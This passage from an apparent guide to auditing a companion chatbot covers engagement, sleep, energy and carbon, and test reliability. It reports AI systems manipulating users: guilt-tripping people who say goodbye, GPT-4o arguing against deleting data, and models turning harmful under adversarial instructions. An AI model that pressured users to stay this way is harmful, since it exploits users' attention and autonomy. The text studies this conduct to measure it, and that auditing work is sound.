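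A user who stops can also be leaving for good. In 2025, Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", in a message quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes a HumaneBench conversation in which a simulated user asked GPT-4o to delete personal information, and the model responded with reasons to keep it and a question about what the worry was. An auditor can test cancellation and deletion in the same way as a goodbye, but should report them separately because they happen rarely and matter more to the company's income.

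### Long sessions

The argument for counting hours is that heavy use does harm. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested this in a four-week randomised trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

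In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. The first version reported some benefits of voice over text, so it matters which version is cited. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. Participants averaged little more than five minutes a day, so the trial is a poor guide to the effects of using a chatbot for three hours in an evening. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.

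A larger trial in France had a comparison group without a chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers asked half of 12,365 adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but they reported more loneliness and lower life satisfaction than the others, ate more meals alone, and spent less time in person with friends and family.

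Meals and time with friends are close to what "human rhythms" suggests, and random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot caused the change. But Osmonbekov doesn't give the size of the change, which matters because with some 6,000 people in each group, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. In contrast, nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot reported less loneliness after using a chatbot. Neither randomised trial compared long sessions with short ones, so neither supports a limit of an hour or any other length.

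Some users describe a chatbot habit they cannot control. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and found three patterns: escape into role play, attachment to a companion, and endless questioning. Users described conflict between their chatbot use and the rest of their lives, and relapses after trying to stop. People who post about addiction are not a representative sample of users, so the entries can't show how common the problem is. Researchers have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction, and critics doubt that the evidence of harm justifies the term.

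Symptoms of overuse are more useful to an auditor than hours of use. Trying to stop and failing is a sign that the time someone spends with a chatbot has become a problem, while another user may spend the same amount of time on productive work. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who used chatbots mainly to find information reported greater well-being. The auditor could ask a sample of users whether they have tried to cut down, and report the answers alongside their hours of use.

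### What HumaneBench measures

HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, a group of developers and researchers based mainly in Silicon Valley. Its first principle is that technology should respect a user's attention as "a finite, precious resource", as Bellan (2025) reports in *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*. The other seven principles include meaningful choices, healthy relationships and long-term well-being.

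The group gave models 800 scenarios, such as a student who plans to stay up all night before an exam. Each model answered under three conditions: with no special instructions, with instructions to follow the humane principles, and with instructions to disregard them. Three judge models and some human scorers rated the answers on a scale from -1 to 1.

Published accounts of the results differ. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?*, an announcement of an online discussion, reports that 14 models were tested, of which 71% turned harmful when told to disregard the principles and three held firm. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*, which draws on the group's blog, reports 15 models, of which 67% turned harmful and four held firm. Both percentages correspond to ten models. GPT-5.1 is among the four that held firm but not the earlier three, so the group most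 likely added it after the first count. Bellan's article has the earlier figures, and a later copy of it, TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being*, has the newer ones.

Neither percentage measures how often harm occurs in everyday use. According to Rumage, the hostile instructions were meant to simulate how a user's own words might steer a model, for example by expressing loneliness. But an outright order to ignore human well-being is a much stronger push than an expression of loneliness, which only hints at a need.

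The result without special instructions is more relevant to the companion chatbot. All models scored above 0.5 overall, but nearly all did badly on attention. When users had been chatting for hours or were using the AI to avoid real tasks, the models encouraged them to continue instead of suggesting a break. The group takes this as a sign that developers train models to maximise engagement. That is possible, but a model could also have learned that a helpful answer ends with an offer of more help. A later MIT Media Lab benchmark found a similar pattern. In *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, models avoided soliciting further engagement in only 1.7% of emotionally oriented stress tests.

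HumaneBench's scores need some caution. Two of the three judge models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also among the four models that held firm, and a judge model may score its own answers leniently. The benchmark's definition of humane behaviour is also one group's view. Andalib Samandari, who helped develop the benchmark, told Rumage that people in other cultures might want a humane AI to behave differently. A habit can also form gradually, and Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that tests of single replies miss repeated encouragement of dependence.

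An auditor can reuse the attention scenarios with the company's own instructions in place, and should also check what information about time the model receives. A language model has no clock, so it can't detect that a user has been talking for four hours, or that it is 3 a.m., unless the app or the user supplies that information. If the app never passes on the time, the company can fix the fault without changing the model.

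### Break reminders and the law

Several legislatures have defined long sessions in terms a company can measure. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted features that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that provision.

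New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, applies to users of any age. It requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The notice does not have to mention taking a break.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025, which called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and prohibited emotional companionship services from obstructing users who want to leave. The second rule covers the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues measured. A chatbot in California or New York could show its reminder on time and then pressure the user to stay. An auditor working in China should check the draft against the text in force.

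European action has so far concentrated on social media. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission criticised endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. This is not a final decision, and the obligations at issue apply to very large platforms, so they would not cover a small chatbot company. Auditors can still use these signs, since any app's log contains them.

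Evidence from other products suggests that reminders change little. Internal TikTok documents that became public through a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024 describe a test of a 60-minute prompt for teenagers. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In online gambling, Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. Players stopped after a plain message in 0.67% of those sessions. When a fuller message also told them how few people play that long and addressed common false beliefs about winning, they stopped in 1.39%, about twice the share but still a small minority.

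Chatbots may differ, because a reminder in a companion's own voice could influence users more than a pop-up, or could sound like rejection. A company that already shows reminders can easily test whether they work by withholding them from a random group of adults and comparing when sessions end. Until it does, an auditor can report that the chatbot shows reminders but can't claim that they protect users.

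### Nights and interruptions

A chatbot can affect sleep by keeping people up or by waking them. Laboratory research on screens mostly concerns a third effect, the effect of light. Chang, Aeschbach and colleagues (2015) had 12 people read from a printed book or a bright tablet before bed for several nights, and the tablet readers took about ten minutes longer to fall asleep. However, the researchers fixed the bedtime. The greater risk with a companion chatbot is probably that users go to bed later, and an auditor would need users' own sleep records to measure that.

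Notifications are easier to audit because the company decides when to send them. Shen and colleagues list them among the design features that earlier researchers said may contribute to addictive use. This is a reason to examine notifications, though it doesn't prove that they cause a habit. The auditor can take the sending times from the log, convert them to each user's local time, and read the texts. Reading the texts matters because a count by time alone can't distinguish "Your appointment is at nine" from "I've been lonely without you" if both arrive at the same hour.

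Interruptions may also harm people without making their work slower or worse. In an experiment reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people answered emails with or without interruptions. The interrupted group finished faster, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. A company that judged its notifications by how quickly users completed their tasks could conclude that interrupting people helps them.

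### The pace of work

Some AI systems hand out tasks, time them and warn people who fall behind. Labour law supplies part of the standard for auditing these systems. The EU's 2003 Working Time Directive calls for employers to adapt the pattern of work to the worker, in particular to reduce monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. Since 2022, California has prohibited warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks or going to the toilet.

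Such rules translate quite directly into indicators. For a system that assigns deliveries, an auditor could count the share of rest breaks during which it issued a task, and the share of tasks a driver could postpone without penalty. The average time per delivery would be a weaker indicator, since a fast pace may suit an experienced driver on an easy route. The companion chatbot doesn't set anyone's pace at work, so its auditor can leave these indicators out, provided the report explains why.

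### Three indicators on one log

Suppose the chatbot company gives the auditor a log of 1,000 sessions from one month and the 400 unprompted messages the app sent that month. All figures in this example are invented. A session ends when the user has written nothing for 30 minutes, and night runs from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. in the user's time zone.

| Indicator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions over an hour | 120 of 1,000 sessions | 12% |
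| Goodbyes met with an attempt to prolong the chat | 45 of 180 goodbyes | 25% |
| Unprompted messages sent at night | 60 of 400 messages | 15% |

The choice of denominator matters most for the second indicator. The company could truthfully report that its chatbot tried to hold users back in only 4.5% of sessions, because most sessions contain no goodbye. But the chatbot did so after one in four goodbyes. With 180 goodbyes, the margin of error on the one-in-four figure is about six percentage points, and it is larger if a few users account for many of the goodbyes.

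Reminders at the legal limits would reach few of the sessions in the log. If 18 sessions lasted more than two hours and five lasted more than three, a reminder after two hours would reach 1.8% of sessions, and one after three hours would reach 0.5%. A user who talks for 50 minutes, makes dinner and comes back for another 50 would see neither reminder.

The first indicator is misleading for a novelist who spends three hours revising a chapter with the chatbot. Her session counts as long, although she planned it and is pleased with the result. If 50 of the 120 long sessions were work of this kind, the share that might deserve concern would be 7%, and that would still include people who were enjoying themselves.

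Counting messages sent at night as disturbances assumes that users sleep at night, which is false for a nurse on night shifts. A message at 3 a.m. reaches her while she is awake at work and counts against the company, while one at 11 a.m. wakes her and does not count. Suppose 60 of 400 messages (15%) were sent at night, and the auditor asks users when they sleep. If 22 of the night messages reached people who were awake and 14 daytime messages reached people who were asleep, the corrected figure is 52 of 400, or 13%. The total changes little, but more than a quarter of the disturbing messages were sent during the day, so the original count left them out and a ban on night messages would not have stopped them.

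The second indicator works for both users. When the nurse says goodbye at four in the morning, or the novelist after three hours, each has said what she wants, and a reply that tries to keep her talking counts the same in both cases. The auditor needs no theory of how long a conversation should last or when people ought to sleep. The indicator's weakness is that it gives no information about the 820 sessions in which nobody said goodbye.

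The other two indicators can share this strength if the app lets users set their own limits. The auditor would then count sessions in which the chatbot encouraged users to continue past their chosen stopping time, and unprompted messages sent during users' quiet hours. This requires the company to store when people sleep, which is sensitive information, and users who never open the settings will get whatever default the company picks. If the app has no such settings, the auditor can still publish the clock-based figures as a description of use and base the verdict on the goodbyes.

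## Measuring energy, water and carbon

Energy, water and carbon have agreed physical units, so auditors can avoid most of the disputes over definition that arise when measuring manipulation and human rhythms. But published figures for the energy used to produce a single chatbot reply differ by a factor of ten or more, largely because researchers have counted different machines, stages of work and kinds of reply. The literature on AI ethics contains few measures of sustainability, but engineers have developed methods that auditors can use.

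The auditor has to decide what to count, what unit of work to divide by, and how to convert electricity into carbon. These choices can change the result more than any improvement the company makes to its product.

### What to count

A measurement's system boundary defines which equipment, stages and people it covers. In an unusually detailed example from Google, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, enough to run a television for just under nine seconds. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, which outsiders cannot do.

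| Component | Energy per median prompt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | The processors that run the model |
| Host computer | 0.06 Wh | Ordinary processors and memory |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | Spare capacity for busy periods and breakdowns |
| Overhead | 0.02 Wh | Cooling and power conversion |

Google also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, to match the way earlier studies measured energy. This is lower than the 0.24 Wh figure by a factor of 2.4, for two reasons. Counting only the AI chips lowers the result to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.7. Using data only from the most efficient tenth of data centres lowers it by a further factor of 1.4. If the developer of the chatbot's model supplies a low number, the auditor should therefore ask which data centres it covers as well as which machines.

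Even Google's wider boundary leaves out training, data storage, external networks and users' devices. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a broader life-cycle analysis, which the French company commissioned and which counts impacts from hardware manufacture onwards. By January 2025, after 18 months of use, its model Mistral Large 2 had caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect) and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. Training accounted for more than 85% of the emissions and 91% of the water, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

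To include training in the figure for one reply, an auditor has to spread its impact over all the replies the model will ever produce. Training's 85% share comes to about 17,300 tonnes. For hypothetical lifetime totals of 10 billion and 100 billion replies, that adds 1.7 g and 0.17 g per reply, respectively. Nobody knows the real total until the developer retires the model, so a developer can lower its figure per reply by forecasting more replies. Mistral AI proposes that developers publish the total for training and the additional impact of each reply separately, which avoids the forecast.

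### Per reply, per token or per completed task

A reply is the most familiar unit of measurement, but replies vary enormously in length. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median energy per prompt because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. To find it, they calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. The result describes a typical prompt reasonably well but gives almost no information about the most demanding ones. Multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total.

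Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries can underestimate a service's total energy use. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) simulated queries to large models and found a median of 0.31 Wh. A billion queries at that rate would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh), but they estimate that serving a billion queries in a day would use 0.7 GWh, because long queries add heavily to the total and the service also needs networks and spare machines.

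Dividing energy use by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, corrects for length but can conceal extra computation. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model solving mathematics competition problems with and without "thinking", a long stretch of reasoning text before the answer. Energy per token differed by less than 1%, but energy per problem rose from 178 to 313 kilojoules (about 50 to 87 Wh) with thinking on, because the model wrote 75% more text. A company that reported only energy per token could turn thinking on for every message, and its reported figure would barely change.

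#### Reasoning models and agents

In December 2025 the AI Energy Score project tested 40 open models on 1,000 prompts and found that reasoning multiplied energy use by 30 on average (Metz and Bass, 2025, *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*). A slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1 used 50 Wh for the whole set without reasoning and 7,626 Wh with it. Energy use rose much less for OpenAI's largest open model, from 5,313 Wh on its low reasoning setting to 8,504 Wh on high, though it was already reasoning at the low setting.

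Agents use even more energy, because one request can set off dozens of steps. Luo and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion parameters 50 software repair tasks and measured the whole server's energy use. Each task used about 830 Wh, as much as roughly 3,500 median Gemini prompts. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the server worked on one request at a time, while commercial services process many users' requests together and so use less energy per request. On the same server, raising the load of ordinary chat requests from one to 16 per second cut the energy per token by a factor of 3.2.

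Estimates for commercial agents are far less certain. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) recorded ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had token counts but no access to Anthropic's energy meters, so they estimated the energy used in two ways, getting about 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) with one method and about 250 kWh with the other.

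The two estimators differ in whether they count the energy used to read stored text from earlier in the conversation. At each step, the agent sends the model the whole conversation again. The provider stores its earlier calculations for the repeated part, so the model does not have to process that text again, but it still reads the stored calculations for every new token it writes. The agent read about 260 stored tokens for each one it generated. EcoLogits, which gives the lower estimate, bases its energy figure for the AI chips on output alone. The other estimator adds energy for reading the stored text. Nobody has checked either against metered energy for conversations this long, and Vartziotis and colleagues place their own result towards the high end of the plausible range.

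The companion chatbot app stores earlier conversations. If it feeds months of them into the model with every message, a one-line reply could use several times the energy of the same reply in a fresh chat. An estimator that counts only output would give the same figure for both.

| Unit of work | Energy | How researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues metered Google's own machines |
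| Ordinary query to a large model | 0.31 Wh (median) | Oviedo and colleagues simulated a busy service |
| Long reasoning query | 3.91 Wh (median) | Same simulation |
| Competition mathematics problem, with thinking | 87 Wh | Luo and colleagues metered one server |
| Software repair by an agent | 830 Wh | Same server |
| One request to a commercial programming agent | 13 or 330 Wh (average) | Vartziotis and colleagues used two estimators |

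*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review that calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored", suggests measuring it per successfully completed task, which is probably the most informative unit. This means dividing the total energy, including that of failed attempts, by the number of successes. If an agent used 830 Wh per attempt and succeeded half the time (an invented rate), each success would take 1,660 Wh. A model that uses less energy per attempt could therefore use more per success if it fails more often.

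A conversation for company has no completed task. Energy per user per month suits the companion chatbot better than energy per reply, because it rises when the chatbot prolongs conversations. Suppose an average user receives 300 replies a month at 0.24 Wh each, or 72 Wh in all. If the company adds guilt trips that keep people talking, and the number rises to 400, energy per reply stays the same while energy per user rises to 96 Wh. (The numbers of replies are invented.)

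### From electricity to carbon

The carbon emissions from a kilowatt-hour of electricity depend on how power stations generated it. Under location-based accounting, the auditor applies the carbon intensity of the local grid, usually its yearly average. Under market-based accounting, a company may also take credit for clean energy it has bought, even if its machines use the same mix of electricity as everyone else on the grid. In 2024, Google's electricity had a carbon intensity of 345 g/kWh under location-based accounting and 94 g/kWh under market-based accounting.

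Google's published figure of 0.03 g per Gemini prompt uses the market-based intensity. Mistral AI reports 1.14 g for a 400-token reply, more than 30 times as much, but uses location-based accounting. On a location basis, the Gemini prompt comes to about 0.09 g, which reduces the ratio to about 12. Differences in the models, the length of replies and how each company counts manufacturing may account for the rest, so the two disclosures don't show how much more efficient one company is than the other.

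Market-based figures are useful because they give companies a reason to pay for clean power. Location-based figures are better for judging a product, since its design affects how much electricity it uses but not the energy contracts its owner signs.

#### The Software Carbon Intensity formula

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* sets out a standard calculation. The foundation is an industry body whose steering members include Google and Microsoft. ISO/IEC (2024) published the specification as an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, on 22 March 2024. The formula is:

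SCI = (E × I + M) / R

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| E | Energy the software consumes, including energy for machines reserved for it but idle | kWh |
| I | Carbon intensity of the local grid, without credit for purchased clean energy | g of CO₂ equivalent per kWh |
| M | Embodied emissions, the software's share of emissions from making and disposing of the hardware | g of CO₂ equivalent |
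| R | Functional unit, such as a request, a user or a minute of use | Whatever the tester chooses |

To calculate M, the tester multiplies a device's total embodied emissions by the fraction of its lifespan for which the software reserves it and by the fraction of its capacity reserved during that time. If making and disposing of a server causes 1,000 kg of emissions and the server lasts four years, reserving all of it for one hour adds about 28.5 g to M, and reserving a quarter of it adds about 7 g.

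The specification requires the tester to publish the boundary and method with the score. It excludes carbon offsets and clean energy purchases, so a company can improve its score only by using less energy, less hardware or a cleaner grid. However, the tester still chooses R. The companion chatbot would get one score per reply and another per user, and only the per-user score would get worse if the chatbot started pleading with people to stay.

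The foundation has since extended the standard to AI. The extension has a provider score, which covers the development and training of a model, and a consumer score, which covers its operation (Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*). In the companion chatbot's case, the provider score would mainly concern the developer and the consumer score the company that sells the app. The foundation's timeline puts ratification in late 2025 and a planned submission to ISO in the second quarter of 2026 (Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*).

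#### A worked example

This example uses the Gemini figure of 0.24 Wh (0.00024 kWh) as E, one prompt as R, and two invented grids. The prompt causes 0.096 g of emissions on a grid with an intensity of 400 g/kWh and 0.024 g on a grid at 100 g/kWh. The table adds the two lower energy figures.

| What the energy figure covers | Energy | At 400 g/kWh | At 100 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components, average across Google's machines | 0.24 Wh | 0.096 g | 0.024 g |
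| AI chips only, same machines | 0.14 Wh | 0.056 g | 0.014 g |
| AI chips only, most efficient data centres | 0.10 Wh | 0.040 g | 0.010 g |

The highest figure is almost ten times the lowest, though all describe a median prompt to the same assistant. None includes M. Google puts emissions from sources other than electricity, mainly hardware manufacture, at 0.010 g per prompt. Adding that to the first row gives 0.106 g on the dirtier grid and 0.034 g on the cleaner one, so the share from these sources rises from 9% to 29%. As grids get cleaner, an audit that leaves out manufacture will miss a growing share of emissions.

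#### Water

Google calculates water use per prompt by multiplying the energy its machines consume, excluding overhead, by 1.15 litres per kWh, its average water use for cooling. The result is 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops. Mistral AI reports 45 millilitres per reply, over 170 times as much, but its figure covers the whole life cycle, while Google's covers only the water its data centres consume.

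An average across a company's data centres doesn't show where the water came from. A litre matters more in a dry region, and Google says that its new data centres in places with severe water stress will normally use air cooling. Data centres often use water to save electricity on cooling, so an auditor who looked only at energy might favour the data centre that does more harm to its neighbours.

### Benchmarks and labels

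The chatbot company cannot read its supplier's meters, and the supplier may decline to share the readings. If the model or a very similar one is open, the company can use public benchmarks instead.

AI Energy Score, the project that tested the reasoning models, runs models on ten tasks with standard hardware and awards one to five stars. The stars compare a model only with others in its class, and the project recalculates them at each update, so a model can lose stars without using more energy. On the December 2025 leaderboard, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus used about 18 Wh per 1,000 queries and had five stars in the ordinary class. With reasoning on, it used 9,462 Wh and had two stars in the reasoning class. A company could truthfully advertise the five stars while selling the product with reasoning on. The auditor should ask for the watt-hours under the settings that customers use.

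The rating also covers only the energy used by the graphics processors. On the server that Luo and colleagues metered, this would have missed 41–45% of the total energy use. The project processes one request at a time to keep the comparison fair, so its figures for energy per query are higher than they would be in a busy service.

*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) describes a method closer to commercial practice. The tester runs a model in many configurations, records the time and energy each one takes, and picks the one that uses the least energy while still replying fast enough. Energy use therefore depends partly on how long users are willing to wait, and a companion chatbot could perhaps respond slightly more slowly than a program that completes code as someone types. Version 3.0 of the benchmark's leaderboard added reasoning tasks and newer chips in February 2026, according to The ML.ENERGY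 Newsletter's *Release* (2026).

The choice between these methods can greatly change the result. Elsworth and colleagues note that two approaches to measuring Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, differed by a factor of six. If a supplier's model is closed and no similar open one exists, the auditor can use an estimator such as EcoLogits, but its estimates may be too high or too low. It estimated 1.8 to 7 Wh for a short chatbot reply, well above what Google measured for Gemini, but gave the lower of the two results for the programming agent.

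### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Developers who do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. Signatories to the Code of Practice also commit, in its transparency chapter, to keeping this documentation up to date (European Commission, 2025).

The wording doesn't make clear whether the duty covers everyday use as well as training. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, treats use as a gap and proposes an interpretation that would close it. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) summarises the duty as covering both training and operations, which suggests that the Commission now reads it broadly. The difference is considerable for a popular model, which may answer questions for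 years.

The Green Software Foundation objects that the Act does not require developers to measure carbon emissions, does not cover hardware manufacture, sets no standard method, and has the information sent to authorities without making it public. The lack of public disclosure affects the chatbot's auditor most directly. The company could instead require disclosure in its contract with the developer. AI Energy Score publishes a sample clause for requesting a score from suppliers or, failing that, energy-use figures for typical workloads.

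A common method for measuring AI's energy use has been slow to arrive. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document according to which the Commission had moved the methodology for estimating energy consumption down its list of priorities in February 2026. But in April the Commission opened a consultation on measurement, which ran until 15 May. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the responses will feed into a measurement framework and the design of a possible energy and emissions label for AI. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), a draft dated 26 March, would create a common rating scheme for data centres. Such a rating could help the auditor check the overhead part of a supplier's figure, but it would not rate the chatbot itself.

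### Efficiency and total use

The climate responds to total emissions, which none of the figures per reply measure. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. If the number of prompts had grown 50-fold over that period, with the same mix of long and short ones, total energy use would still have risen by about half.

Efficiency may even cause some of the growth. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more economical steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Economists call the part of an expected saving that extra use cancels out the rebound effect. Suppose the chatbot company sends 10 million replies a month at 0.24 Wh, or 2,400 kWh in total, and then halves the energy per reply. It expects to save 1,200 kWh. But because replies are now cheaper,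 it lifts the daily limit on free messages, and the number of replies rises to 15 million. The total is 1,800 kWh, so the company has saved only 600 kWh, and the rebound is 50%. At 20 million replies it would have saved nothing. (The numbers of replies are invented.)

Growth in use alone doesn't prove a rebound, since people might have used the chatbot more anyway. Elsworth and colleagues mention that Google's electricity consumption rose from 2023 to 2024, but that increase covers the whole company and mostly predates the efficiency gain they measured. To attribute growth to efficiency, the auditor would need evidence such as a price cut or a higher message limit that resulted directly from the lower cost.

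One reply to the objection is that total use would be even higher without the efficiency gains. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a service with a billion queries a day would need 1.7 GWh if a tenth of them were long reasoning queries, and that foreseeable improvements could cut this to 0.8 GWh. However, their calculation holds the number of queries fixed, so it assumes there is no rebound.

Rates and totals serve different purposes. Engineers need a rate to tell whether a software change helped, because the total also changes with the number of customers. The Green Software Foundation accordingly describes its score as a rate rather than a total. A company with this good reason to calculate a rate should still publish the total. Doing so requires no new measurement, since calculating an average per reply already involves dividing a total by the number of replies.

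Defenders of AI also argue that a single company's total is tiny, which is true of the chatbot company. Data centres as a whole used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects their demand to double by 2030, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*. An audit of one product can establish whether the product's consumption is rising and whether the company's decisions are the reason, but not whether the growth in data centres' demand is acceptable.

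### Whether the use is justified

A meter records how much of a resource an AI system uses, but judging whether that use is wasteful also requires knowing what it achieved. An agent that spends 830 Wh repairing a hospital's booking system may have used the energy well, while a companion chatbot that spends 0.24 Wh trying to keep a tired user from logging off has wasted even that small amount. The people who bear the costs may also get none of the benefit. Metz and Bass cite a Bloomberg investigation that found wholesale electricity prices up to 267% higher than five years earlier in areas near data centres.

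The auditor can still test for one kind of waste without judging what a conversation is worth, by asking whether the company could have achieved the same result with fewer resources. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared six models on programming tasks and found that one used 6.4 times as much energy as another of similar size. It recommends judging the energy used to reach "sufficient task performance", so that a model gets no credit for saving energy by doing poor work.

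For the companion chatbot, the auditor could have the model answer 100 small-talk messages twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, and ask users to compare the replies without knowing which was which. If users saw no difference in, say, 80 cases, the extra energy in those cases brought no benefit they could notice. That would be better evidence of waste than the energy figure alone, and the company could act on it by switching reasoning off for small talk.

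## Checking that an indicator gives consistent results

A power meter gives almost the same figure when it reads the same server twice under the same load, but tests of behaviour are less steady. Suppose an auditor sends the companion chatbot 200 scripted goodbyes on Monday, and it tries to prolong 50 of the conversations. The auditor repeats the test on Thursday and counts 36, although the company changed nothing in between. (All figures for the chatbot in this section are invented.) Ordinary sampling error could explain a difference of this size, but so could the chatbot's randomness, the wording of the goodbyes, the simulated user, the judge model or the people who check the labels. To tell these apart, the auditor has to vary one and hold the others fixed.

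### The chatbot and the test conversations

A language model picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. The average rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, the steadiest setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. The paper recommends running each prompt at least three times. The auditor should also use the app's own temperature, since testing at 0 would make an app that runs at a higher temperature look more consistent than it is.

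Three runs are few for a rare or important case. If the chatbot pleads in reply to a particular message one time in three, a single run will miss this two-thirds of the time, and three runs will all miss it about 30% of the time. To make a claim about one message, such as a hint at suicide, the auditor therefore needs to send it many times. To estimate an overall rate, the auditor learns more from 600 different goodbyes than from 200 sent three times each.

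The next step is to vary the wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reviews research which found that rephrasing a question changes individual answers even when the total score and the rough order of models stay the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests reporting results over several phrasings, including how often a model succeeds with all of them and with at least one. For the chatbot, the auditor could write each goodbye in five ways, from "I think I'll log off now" to "gtg, dinner", and report the share of situations in which all five got a clean reply.

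Some of this apparent instability comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the sensitivity to rigid scoring methods, which reject correct answers that use unexpected words. A script that searches the chatbot's replies for "don't leave" would miss "must you go already?", so the chatbot would look inconsistent even if it had pleaded both times. Before concluding that the chatbot is inconsistent, the auditor should read the replies where rewording the prompt changed the result.

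If a language model plays the user, the choice of model also affects the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated shoppers with real people in four countries. The tested agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulated shoppers were also more polite than real people and asked more questions. In a test of how a chatbot responds to goodbyes, a simulated user who politely answers every question would make the chatbot seem better at keeping people in the conversation than it is.

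The simplest check is to run the same scenarios with a second simulator from another developer. A better check is to have volunteers hold some of the conversations and compare the results. Caban recommends at least 50 matched tasks and separate results for at least two groups of users, because the simulators in that experiment matched speakers of African American English less well than speakers of standard American English.

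### The judge model

The auditor can test a judge model by giving it the same transcripts again with the same instructions and counting how many labels change. The next step is to reword the instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judge prompts and found that six features of wording, including role, length and the layout of the criteria, explained differences in agreement between models no better than random grouping did. The auditor therefore can't count on a particular style of instruction, such as telling the judge that it is an expert, to make the labels more dependable, and has to try several versions on the actual transcripts and report how much the results vary.

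Repeating the test with the same judge can't reveal a bias that the judge shows every time, such as the leniency of DarkBench's Gemini judge towards Gemini models. Detecting such a bias requires a second judge from a different developer, or human raters.

It also helps to make the judge quote the words it bases each label on, and to search the transcript for them. Caban had three language models classify 55 research papers in this way. Between 8% and 10% of the sentences they quoted as evidence were not in the paper. A person should check any label with an invented quotation, though the label may still be right.

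### The human raters

The auditor checks the judge against labels that people supply, and people also disagree. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues had coders read conversations with scripted dark patterns, the coders' labels matched the script substantially but not perfectly. The auditor can measure this disagreement by having two people label the same replies separately, before discussing them, and calculating how far they agree beyond chance.

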